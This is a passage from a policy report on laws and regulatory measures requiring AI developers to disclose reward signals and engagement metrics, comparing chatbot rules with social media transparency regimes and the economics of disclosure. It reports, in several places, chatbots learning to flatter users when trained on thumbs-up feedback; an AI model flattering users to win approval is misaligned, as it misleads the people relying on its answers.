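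This is tiered disclosure, with the most detail for auditors and the least for the public. No provision mentions reward signals or launch metrics, but an auditor judging whether a company took reasonable measures against flattery could fairly ask whether it also trained the model on children's thumbs-up clicks. Auditors may or may not ask this, because the law doesn't list the documents they must examine. The Attorney General should at least receive a summary of the test results that auditors review.

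A weakness in the timing is that the company initially decides whether an update is a "substantial modification", meaning one that materially changes how the chatbot works or performs. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, so it might not have carried out an assessment. A company needs an extra audit before release only if its own assessment finds a higher risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue, including the makers of many specialist companion apps, need no audit until 2032.

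Penalties under SB 1119 could far exceed those under SB 53. SB 1119 sets penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 100,000 Californian children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million.

#### New York's S9051B

New York relies on a ban and requires almost no reporting. Its first law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers crisis protocols and notices. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed a much stricter law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

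The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits twelve kinds of chatbot feature for users under 18, including flattery or sycophancy and output that optimises engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails. It covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, which can include general assistants such as ChatGPT. A company must treat users as minors until it has established that they are adults.

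The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and courts may order a company to give up profits. Because the law applies to features that produce the banned output "at any point" in a conversation, prosecutors could prove flattery from a chat log without knowing what reward the company used in training, which is often hard to find out.

The rule on engagement is harder to enforce. A message such as "Don't go yet" might come from training for longer sessions, from a system prompt or from imitation of films and novels. To show that the message optimises engagement, prosecutors may need the company's training records and metrics. S9051B does not require companies to keep or submit these, so the Attorney General would have to demand them in an investigation or lawsuit. That route is slow and has so far revealed little about other chatbots.

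Critics also object to the law's breadth. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy to a chatbot and asks the next day about a chocolate bar. The chatbot might not be allowed to warn the child, because the law restricts the use of personal information from earlier sessions. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, fears that companies will restrict tutoring and homework help. Brinsa also notes that New York's law, unlike California's, gives companies no process to follow, and it remains unclear whether one unexpected compliment could bring a penalty.

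The company that provides a chatbot to users is responsible for it, even if another company trained the model. The provider could be fined because its licensed model flatters children, yet have no legal right to find out whether the developer rewarded flattery during training. A rule requiring developers to disclose this to providers would help, and developers would not have to publish anything.

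### Federal orders, bills and letters

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, made the broadest American request for engagement data in September 2025, when it sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked the companies how they make money from user engagement, how their chatbots process users' messages and generate answers, and how they test for harm before and after release.

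The FTC issued these orders under section 6(b) of its founding law, which allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of an offence. Recipients must answer, and the agency can go to court if they refuse. A company would struggle to explain fully how it earns money from engagement without naming the metrics it tracks, so the orders may cover launch metrics and even team targets. A regulator can therefore ask for this material without a new statute. But these orders were a one-time request to seven companies, so they don't provide regular disclosure, and the law prevents the FTC from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

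Congress has considered a permanent rule. In March 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the FTC to decide, with other agencies, what the developers of the largest models must publish about how they train them. The FTC could then choose whether to include reward signals or launch metrics.

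Beyer said he wanted some insight into training and testing, but did not want companies "giving away their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math". That suggests he might accept a public list of reward signals but would probably resist a table of weights. The nonprofit Mental Health America supports the bill. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, told Bloomberg Government that companies may distrust rules written by an agency that critics see as politicised. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects the disclosures to produce more lawsuits. The bill gained another Republican sponsor within a week, but Congress has not enacted it.

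Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a separate bill in September. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Penalties that large would give even the largest companies a reason to answer the board, but how much they revealed about user feedback would depend on what the board could ask. The White House wants a national framework that overrides state AI laws. If Congress passed a weak standard that did this, some of the state duties described above could disappear without being replaced.

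Senators have also requested disclosures without legislation. In December 2025, Schatz, Katie Britt, James Lankford and Chris Coons wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Character.AI and Luka, which makes the companion app Replika. They compared model and system cards to nutrition labels and asked for timely, consistent disclosures with each release, according to the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025). They also asked the companies to commit to long-term research on how chatbots affect users' emotional wellbeing. Companies face no fine for ignoring such a letter, and nine months later the training section of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra still listed no user signals.

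### The rules side by side

| Law or measure | What it covers | Who receives the information | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | What the model is designed to optimise for; training methods and design choices | AI Office on request; national authorities through it | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, training summary | Types of training content, including user interactions | Public | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
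| EU Code of Practice, Model Reports | Intended behaviour and system prompts of models with systemic risk | AI Office | August 2025, for signatories |
| California SB 53 | Intended uses; catastrophic-risk assessments | Public | January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets and how they serve the system's purpose | Public | January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Crisis protocols; number of crisis referrals | Public; Office of Suicide Prevention | January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 |
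| California SB 1119 | Risks to children; limits on flattery, reliance and time spent | Auditor; summaries to Attorney General and public | July 2027; first audits by January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic-risk safeguards; safety incidents | Public; state regulator | January 2027 |
| New York S9051B | Ban on flattery and some engagement features for minors | Nobody; no reporting duty | January 2027 |
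| Companion laws in ten other states | AI notices and crisis protocols; most restrict engagement features for minors | Users; some protocols public | Hawaii in force; the other nine in 2027 |
| FTC orders | Income from engagement; testing for harm | FTC | Issued September 2025 |
| H.R. 8094 | Training and testing information chosen by the FTC | Public | Not enacted |

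## What social media disclosure rules have produced

Social media companies rank posts by predicted user behaviour and test changes on live users, much as chatbot developers now do. The results of disclosure rules for those companies are therefore the closest evidence of what happens when governments ask for such metrics. The companies have published a great deal about the posts they remove but very little about what their ranking systems reward. Most of the exact numbers on ranking came from leaks and court cases.

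### Transparency reports and Facebook's ranking weights

The first disclosures were voluntary. Google began publishing counts of government requests in 2010, and other companies followed. In May 2018 Facebook released its first count of what it had removed under its own rules, including 837 million pieces of spam in three months. Such figures indicate roughly how much a company moderates, but not why a user sees one permitted post before another.

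In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. He did not explain how interactions would be scored. The scoring became public in September 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation for five, and a significant comment or message for 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

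In an invented example that leaves the multipliers aside, a holiday photo with 100 likes and one long comment scores 130. A post that starts an argument, with 20 likes, ten angry reactions and five long comments, scores 220, although only about a third as many people responded. Someone who knew that Facebook favoured meaningful interactions, but not the numbers used to score them, would probably not have expected the argument to score higher.

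The *Journal* also reported that Facebook's researchers had warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it did well in the new ranking. These groups could see the effect in their own traffic years before the public saw the point values. The documents are better evidence of what Facebook rewarded than of how much harm this caused, since politics was becoming angrier for other reasons too.

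Facebook changed the weights repeatedly. *The Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that an angry reaction was worth five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and nothing from September 2020. A list of weights published in 2018 would have been out of date by September 2020, so a disclosure rule needs to cover changes as well as the starting values.

Court cases have also revealed some targets for time spent. In February 2026, at a Los Angeles trial over claims that Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman's mental health, her lawyer showed jurors an internal Instagram document listing milestones for average daily use, which rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg testified that Meta had once set goals for time spent but had since moved away from them. A company could avoid a disclosure rule that covered only "targets" by distinguishing milestones from goals in this way,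 so the rule would need to cover any usage figure that managers regularly compare with a planned level.

### Moderation reports and "main parameters" in the EU

The Digital Services Act replaced voluntary reporting with legal duties. The strictest apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

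| DSA article | What the company must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Counts of content-moderation decisions, orders and complaints | Public |
| 27 | Main parameters of recommender systems | Public, in the terms and conditions |
| 34 and 35 | Systemic-risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks | Regulators; later the public |
| 37 | Yearly independent audit | Regulators; later the public |
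| 40 | Internal data and explanations of algorithms | Regulators; vetted researchers for some data |
| 42 | Published versions of the assessments and audits | Public, with redactions |

Article 15 continues the practice of counting removals. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, companies must report the number of official orders and user notices they received, the action they took, and how often they reversed a decision after a complaint. A company that moderates with software must also report indicators of the software's accuracy and its possible error rate. The article does not require comparable figures for the software that chooses which posts to show.

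Article 27 covers that software, called a recommender system. A platform must explain the system's "main parameters" in plain language, including the most significant criteria. *Better Feeds* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) notes that the platform must also give the reasons for the relative importance of those criteria. Verfassungsblog (2023) called this some progress, because companies had become much more open about moderation but still gave few details of their recommendations.

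Progress has been limited because the article doesn't require platforms to disclose numbers. A platform could write that it considers comments, likes and viewing time, in that order of importance, without revealing whether a comment counts for twice as much as a like or 30 times as much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre whose guide calls for ranking weights to be public, says companies can interpret the wording in several ways. It also says the first audits found large differences in how platforms defined their recommender systems. The EU's AI Act is similarly unclear about reward weights.

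Plain-language explanations are meant to help users choose their settings, but few people change them. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Report on Emerging Technology and Its Effects on Youth Well-Being* (2025) cites a feature for hiding the number of likes on posts, which only 0.72% of users used. The report cautions that low use does not mean people don't want the protection. Still, the low use suggests that telling users about an engagement metric will not by itself do much to reduce its effect on them.

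### Risk assessments with few metrics

Articles 34 and 35 could lead to much more disclosure. They require very large services to assess each year the risks that arise from their design, including their recommender systems, and to take reasonable measures to reduce them. These risks include harm to minors and to users' mental well-being. A serious assessment of compulsive use would need figures on how long and how often people use the service, and on how those figures change when the company changes a feature.

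Nineteen services published their first assessments and audits in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that most of them paid too little attention to platform design and were vague about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions. It gives YouTube as an example. YouTube considered whether its design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children and listed tools such as screen-time limits, but it did not say whether those tools reduce the risk. It would have been useful to compare viewing time between children who received a reminder to stop and a similar group who did not.

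Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* found that Meta's assessment of Facebook concentrated on users who break the platform's rules, and mentioned design mostly where it made their behaviour worse. The assessment omitted or barely mentioned some well-known risks, including excessive use. A risk assessment that focuses on rule-breaking can run to many pages without addressing whether the product causes harm when everyone follows the rules. Chatbot flattery is a risk of this kind, because it can occur without the user or the company breaking a rule.

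Civil society groups reached similar conclusions about the same round. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) found that design choices "driven by engagement metrics" can add significantly to systemic risks, while many companies wrote mainly about content moderation (quoted in Euronews, 2025).

Later rounds of risk assessments do not seem to have solved the problem. A study by the civil liberties group ECNL (2026) found that the assessments still lacked relevant metrics, data and evidence for their claims, and often did not explain how the company had judged a risk's likelihood or severity. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* reports that ECNL also found some of the metrics companies supplied to be irrelevant. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compares the first two rounds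 on elections and public debate. It describes the second as consolidation rather than learning, and calls for measurable indicators that outsiders could use to check whether a company's measures work.

Most of these reviewers campaign for stricter regulation, so they may be hard to satisfy. But they examined public documents in which the companies could have addressed their concerns, and separate reviews made the same complaint about missing metrics. The reviews can't show that the companies lack these metrics, because Meta's and YouTube's full files may contain far more than the published versions.

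According to the Minnesota Attorney General's report, the result follows from requiring companies to say only whether a product is harmful, because they can always answer no by defining harm narrowly or not looking for it carefully. The report predicted that risk assessments would keep disappointing until regulators gave more specific guidance. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who has campaigned for a different kind of disclosure law, helped with the report, but the later European reviews support its prediction.

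EU authorities have not yet filled the gap with their own summary. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, has published a first overview of systemic risks. According to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the overview repeats companies' own findings, such as X's statement that abuse leads some users to censor themselves. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board for covering only risks that have already occurred, although the DSA also covers foreseeable ones. It adds that readers cannot trace the Board's claims to particular sources or see which risks are most common on which service.

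### Audits, data access and redactions

Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks each very large service every year. The company pays the auditor, and *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) points out that the company also selects it. The larger problem may be that the auditor has no agreed measure to apply. Two platforms that define their recommender systems differently can both pass an audit without giving the public comparable information. An audit of a chatbot's training would have the same weakness unless the law first defined a reward signal and a launch metric.

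Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators demand data and an explanation of how a company designed and tested its algorithms, which would include A/B tests. Vetted researchers can request internal data for studies of systemic risk, and other researchers can use data already publicly accessible on the service. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets apply to vetted access.

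It is too early to judge what vetted access will reveal. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, more than two years after the first companies had to assess their risks. They list A/B test results as an example of data that researchers might request, so researchers should in principle be able to study how a ranking change affected time spent. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes an early case involving AI, in which the research group AlgorithmWatch is using its access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites.

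Article 42 makes the assessments and audits public, but slowly. A company has three months to publish them after it receives the auditor's report. It may remove confidential information and details that could weaken its security or harm users, if it gives regulators the full version. The first assessments were due in August 2023 and became public in November 2024, about 15 months later. *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024) says this first release had already raised questions about timing, redactions and inconsistent formats.

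A 15-month delay would be much too long for a chatbot such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months, because the public assessment would often describe a model that users could no longer use. The same delay may be tolerable for a risk that changes little from year to year.

### Enforcement on addictive design

The European Commission, which supervises the largest services, has sometimes obtained more through investigations than the published assessments contain. In October 2024 it asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok about the parameters of their recommender systems and the systems' role in addictive behaviour. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents from X about its recommender system and ordered the company to keep records of future changes to the system. The answers went to the Commission, not the public. This disclosure is still meaningful, because a company ordered to keep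 records cannot later say that it no longer has them.

The clearest success involved TikTok Lite, which launched in France and Spain in April 2024 with a programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The DSA requires a risk assessment before a company introduces a function likely to have a critical effect on systemic risks, and TikTok had not submitted one. The Commission opened proceedings that month, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. However, the case depended on the feature being visible, and regulators would have had more trouble noticing a similar change inside a ranking formula or a reward model.

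In February 2026 the Commission went further and provisionally found that TikTok's design broke the DSA. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it. TikTok rejected the findings and can respond before any final decision. The Commission treated engagement metrics as evidence a company must examine when assessing harm, rather than as private business figures. The same argument would apply to a chatbot developer that tracked how often people returned each day but left the figure out of its risk assessment.

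Companies can also break the rules that help outsiders check them. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The following month it began investigating whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. X is responsible for Grok under the DSA because the chatbot is part of a social network that was already subject to the rules. A separate chatbot app needs its own designation.

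### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", one of the DSA's categories for the biggest services. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional duties for such services. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

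The designation rests on how many people use ChatGPT to search the web. Search Engine Journal reports that the figure of about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU is OpenAI's own count for the search feature. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* has since raised it to 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, compared with about 120 million in late 2025. All three figures are far above the threshold of 45 million. The DSA already makes OpenAI publish one usage metric regularly, but that metric covers only how many people use the search feature, not how long they stay or how often they return.

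The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT now runs web searches automatically for some questions. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and Olaizola Rosenblat reports that OpenAI did not contest this description.

#### Whether ordinary chat is covered

Lawyers and reporters disagree about how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays a Politico report that the designation leaves most conversations outside the rules. The DSA should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for. On this reading, the DSA would not cover much of the flattery and emotional dependence that critics worry about, because these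 arise mainly in conversation.

Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the consultancy AWO, give reasons for a broader reading. Article 34 covers risks from a service and its "related systems", which they argue could include the chat function. Even if it does not, they say, an assessment should examine how OpenAI designs and trains the underlying model, because this affects the information users receive. But they also mention a precedent for the narrower reading, in which the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages.

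The way developers train chatbots supports the broader reading, at least for reward signals. Where the same model writes answers with and without web search, a reward for thumbs-up clicks could make both more agreeable. OpenAI could hardly assess that reward's effect on search answers without describing the reward. Other metrics are easier to separate. For example, OpenAI could report how often people return to use search without reporting how long they chat for companionship.

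#### What the label changes

The Commission could have treated ChatGPT as an online platform, like a social network. Stan argues that this would have suited OpenAI in one respect. Platforms are protected from liability for content their users upload, so the label might have implied that a model's answers were someone else's material.

The choice could limit disclosure, however. Article 27, as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, applies to "providers of online platforms" and does not mention search engines. OpenAI can therefore argue that it need not publish ChatGPT's main parameters. Article 38, which does cover search engines, requires an option that isn't based on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that OpenAI might comply by letting users turn off ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. But she points out that a user may reveal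 a job, an illness or political views within a single conversation, and that the chatbot uses these details in its next answers. It is unclear what an option without profiling would mean in that case.

The duty to assess risks before introducing important functions may prove more useful. Slaughter and May expects it to be demanding for AI companies because these companies update their models often and have little guidance to follow. The duty's usefulness depends largely on whether a new reward counts as a new function. A company that expects an update to be subtle might not assess it in advance, as could also happen under California's SB 1119.

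Even with these gaps, the designation improves on the AI Act by widening who can ask for information. The AI Act lets only regulators ask what a model is designed to optimise for. The DSA adds a yearly auditor and vetted researchers, who could ask for the results of OpenAI's A/B tests if they can connect those results to a systemic risk. If the first assessment is ready in January 2027 and publication takes as long as it did for social media, the public will see it in about spring 2028.

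Advertising in ChatGPT also gives regulators a new reason to ask about engagement, because longer conversations can give a company more chances to show advertisements, as longer scrolling does on social media. A week before the designation, OpenAI began showing advertisements in 31 markets to users of its free and cheapest plans. It will have to consider its advertising system in its risk assessment and publish a searchable record of the advertisements.

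### Minnesota's law on product experiments

Minnesota took a more specific approach. Its *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (Minnesota Statutes, 2024) took effect on 1 July 2025. The act's disclosure section, *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (Minnesota Statutes, 2025), lists facts that platforms must post publicly on their websites. It does not require them to judge whether they cause harm.

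| What a social media platform must post | Closest equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| How it weights its assessments of quality and users' stated preferences against other ranking signals | Reward weights |
| Time spent and other activity at eight points between the 10th and 99.9th percentiles of users | Length and number of chats, for typical and heavy users |
| Number of notifications per day and at night, at the same percentiles | Messages that invite users back |
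| Every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, with its conditions and some results | A/B tests of new models |
| How it limits excessive activity by users | Limits on messages or session length |

The percentiles are a good idea for chatbots because an average can hide the heaviest users, who had the worst outcomes in OpenAI's joint research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so the 800,000 who use it most are above the 99.9th percentile. Under the statute, outsiders would learn the minimum time that anyone in this group spends on the service, without learning who is in it.

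The clause on experiments is the closest any enacted law has come to requiring disclosure of launch evidence. But it has four weaknesses that a law on chatbots should avoid.

First, platforms must report results only for certain kinds of content: posts that users consider high or low quality, posts that match or go against users' stated preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules. A platform does not have to report that an experiment raised time spent or daily use. If the same clause had applied to the A/B test of the HH version of GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to describe the test but not report the higher rate of daily return that helped HH win.

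A platform that never asks users what they think of a post may also have little to report. The Attorney General's report recommends that laws name specific metrics, such as users' reports of negative experiences, so that companies cannot avoid disclosure by no longer collecting the data.

Another gap is that the clause covers experiments that "have been conducted" but sets no deadline for posting descriptions of them and no date from which it starts to apply. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, so a description posted months later would have helped researchers but not the people who were using HH. Platforms also don't have to state which version they released after an experiment or why.

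Almost any live test on a platform with hundreds of millions of users would exceed the 1,000-user threshold, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute says product teams run thousands of experiments a year. A company could comply by posting a list so long that the few important tests would be hard to find. A rule limited to experiments that led to a launch, or that changed a named metric by more than a set amount, would produce fewer and more useful records.

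#### The 2026 amendment and the evidence of compliance

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* amended the section in 2026. From 1 July 2027, platforms must also explain how they estimate users' ages. The wording on experiments, weights and percentiles is unchanged. The same act bans features such as infinite scrolling and autoplaying video for children under 16, so legislators did not rely on disclosure alone. The Legislature also considered a separate bill that would have required more information about algorithms.

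There is little public evidence that companies have complied. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025) reported on the day the law took effect that companies such as Meta, Snapchat and X were due to start publishing. No experiment disclosed under the law has since become a well-known example in the debate over platform design, as Facebook's leaked weights did. Companies may still be complying, because the statute requires each platform only to post the information on its own website, not to send a copy to the state or use a common format. Checking compliance therefore means searching each site, and a central register would make this much easier.

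#### Objections from the industry

CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology firms, wrote to legislators in March 2024 to oppose the original bill. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark* objected that the bill would impose daily limits on engagement and a standard way of ranking posts, harming isolated people and making services less distinctive. These objections do not apply to the disclosure section that became law, which only requires platforms to explain the limits and rankings they use. Iyer (2024), in *Surgeon General wants social media limits*, welcomed the law as an important step and wanted to pursue stronger design rules in later bills.

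Minnesota's law still faced the objection to compelled disclosure. NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, sued the state on 30 June 2025, the day before the law took effect. Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025) lists the case before Judge Nancy Brasel. MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues* reports that the group compares ranking algorithms to the editorial decisions of traditional publishers. MLex's *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law* (2025) quotes the group's claim that the law "weaponizes transparency" to push publishers towards designs the state prefers.

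Paul Taske, a lawyer for NetChoice, told the *Star Tribune* that publishing the algorithms could help bad actors and make American companies less competitive. NetChoice also says the law would force companies to compromise trade secrets and that parts of it are too vague. Jane Kirtley, a professor of media law at the University of Minnesota, told the newspaper that objections to vague laws had succeeded before, because people may censor themselves when they cannot tell what a law forbids. Attorney General Keith Ellison replied that companies had tested addictive algorithms on Minnesotans "effectively in secret".

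Ellison's office had addressed the concern about trade secrets in its report a few months earlier. It argued that a law can specify the signs of harm and the types of product decision that matter, so that a company need not reveal anything else. A developer would then publish what happened to users when it changed a reward, but could keep the reward model private. The office suggested extending the idea to AI by requiring companies to show how their choices of training data affect a model's answers. Developers already run many such comparisons for their own use, so the main extra work would be selecting and explaining the results.

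## Whether disclosure changes conduct or invites gaming

Ellison's proposal assumes that companies will behave better if they have to publish the results of their experiments. Disclosure rules in other fields have changed conduct, but not always for the better. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, surgeons began choosing healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. A rule for chatbots is more likely to work if developers can improve the published figures only by changing what users experience.

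### Why silence does not reveal bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that companies with good news will disclose it without any legal duty, and that customers will then infer that the silent companies have worse news. Suppose five developers test how candid their chatbots are and score 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and that users can check any score a developer publishes. If nobody publishes, users assume each chatbot scores the average, 6. The developers with 10 and 8 gain by publishing. The three silent developers now average 4, so the one with 6 publishes too. That leaves an average of 3, so the developer with 4 publishes, and users can work out that the last one has the worst score.

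Economists call this process unravelling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed studies of health care, education and finance and found that unravelling often does not happen. Lawmakers could leave disclosure to the market if unravelling worked for chatbots, but at least three of its assumptions are doubtful in their case.

Users cannot check developers' claims about their training objectives. Dranove and Jin count a seller's statement as quality disclosure only if outsiders can verify it, and treat the rest as marketing. Any developer can say that it doesn't train its chatbot to keep people talking, so a developer gains little by saying this even when it is true.

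Users also don't know whether a silent developer has bad results or none. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this lets companies with bad results pass for companies with no results. Suppose five untested chatbots would average 6 on a test, and two developers whose chatbots scored 4 and 2 stay silent as well. Users who can't tell the seven chatbots apart would expect the average, 5.1, from each, so the two tested ones look better than they are. A developer may really have no results, as OpenAI had none for sycophancy when it launched its GPT-4o update in April 2025. Developers could not claim to lack results if they had to run a specified test, but they still could if they only had to publish existing results.

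Finally, users have to be suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player could reveal private information to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback. For example, someone whose business plan a chatbot has praised is unlikely to be told later that the praise was flattery.

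### Goodhart's law and unmeasured tasks

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, in work on monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." For example, a model can learn to flatter users when developers train it on thumbs-up clicks.

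Gaming of a metric such as clicks can happen inside a company whether or not outsiders know about the metric, so secrecy doesn't prevent it. Disclosure creates a new risk only when the published figure becomes a target. A sycophancy score would probably become one if customers and regulators used it to compare companies.

Bengt Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 how rewarding a measured task can draw effort away from an unmeasured one. In a simplified version of their model, a product team divides its effort between reducing flattery, which a published test measures, and reducing users' emotional dependence, which nobody measures. Call these efforts e₁ and e₂. The team gains b for each unit of e₁, through better publicity, and m for each unit of e₂, because its members care about users. Its costs are ½e₁² + ½e₂² + c·e₁e₂, where c, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the tasks compete for the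 team's time. As long as neither effort falls below zero, the team does best by choosing:

e₁ = (b − cm) / (1 − c²) and e₂ = (m − cb) / (1 − c²)

With m = 1 and c = 0.5, a larger reward for the published score has this effect:

| Reward for the published score (b) | Effort against flattery | Effort against dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 |

The team works harder overall but eventually stops working on dependence. This happens only if the two tasks compete. If they don't (c is zero), effort against dependence stays the same, and if work on one problem helps with the other, both improve. Both could improve here, because staff who read conversations to find flattery may also notice dependence. If the tasks do compete, a regulator can publish measures of both problems or put less pressure on the one it can measure.

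### Gaming by users and rivals

Critics use the word "gaming" for three problems. Users or rivals may manipulate a signal once they know it counts. A company may improve a published number without improving its product. A company may also continue the same practice under a less worrying name.

NetChoice warns that publishing algorithms could help outside bad actors manipulate them. This is a real risk where feedback is rare. At the rate Han and colleagues reported for Meta's chatbot, a million messages receive about 1,000 hearts, so 100 fake accounts adding ten hearts each would double the total. A seller might do this to make a chatbot recommend its products.

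Anyone can see the feedback buttons and guess that they matter, so a company reveals little to an attacker by disclosing that it uses thumbs-up clicks as a reward. Exact weights would help an attacker judge whether the effort was worthwhile, and the rules for detecting fake accounts would help much more. The risk of gaming therefore justifies keeping fraud filters secret, and perhaps showing weights only to auditors and regulators, but it does little to justify hiding which signals a developer uses.

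### Relabelling

Suppose a developer truthfully says it does not train on time spent, but it does train on the return rate, defined here as the share of users who come back each day. The average time per user is that share multiplied by the minutes each active user spends, so the two measures are closely connected. The figures below are invented.

| Version | Users active each day | Minutes per active user | Average minutes across all users |
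|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 12 | 6.0 |
| A | 60% | 12 | 7.2 |
| B | 60% | 14 | 8.4 |
| C | 60% | 9 | 5.4 |

Version A raises total time by 20%, even though nobody chats longer on a given day. Version B raises it by 40%. Version C gives people useful answers faster, so total time falls by 10% even though they come back more often. Companies have this last outcome in mind when they defend return rates. A reward for returning gives all three versions the same score, and the developer's statement about time spent is true of each.

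An outsider could tell changed conduct from gaming if the developer had to report how every launch affected a fixed list of usage measures, regardless of the reward it had disclosed. Banning one metric by name would achieve much less, because a company can reward a proxy for it, as Meta did with heart reactions.

Companies can also hide a practice by listing too much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that after American rules required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting it than for leaving it out. A developer could write that it "may use ratings, choices, usage patterns and other signals" for every model it releases. This would always be true, but it wouldn't help anyone tell one model from another.

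### Surgeons' report cards

The best evidence on how professionals respond to a published score comes from heart surgery. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass operations, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of risk that were missing from the official data.

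Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared trends in these two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994, using records of elderly patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. They studied everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack as well as those who had bypass surgery. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on did not affect who was in the heart attack group, so it showed what happened to the patients they turned away.

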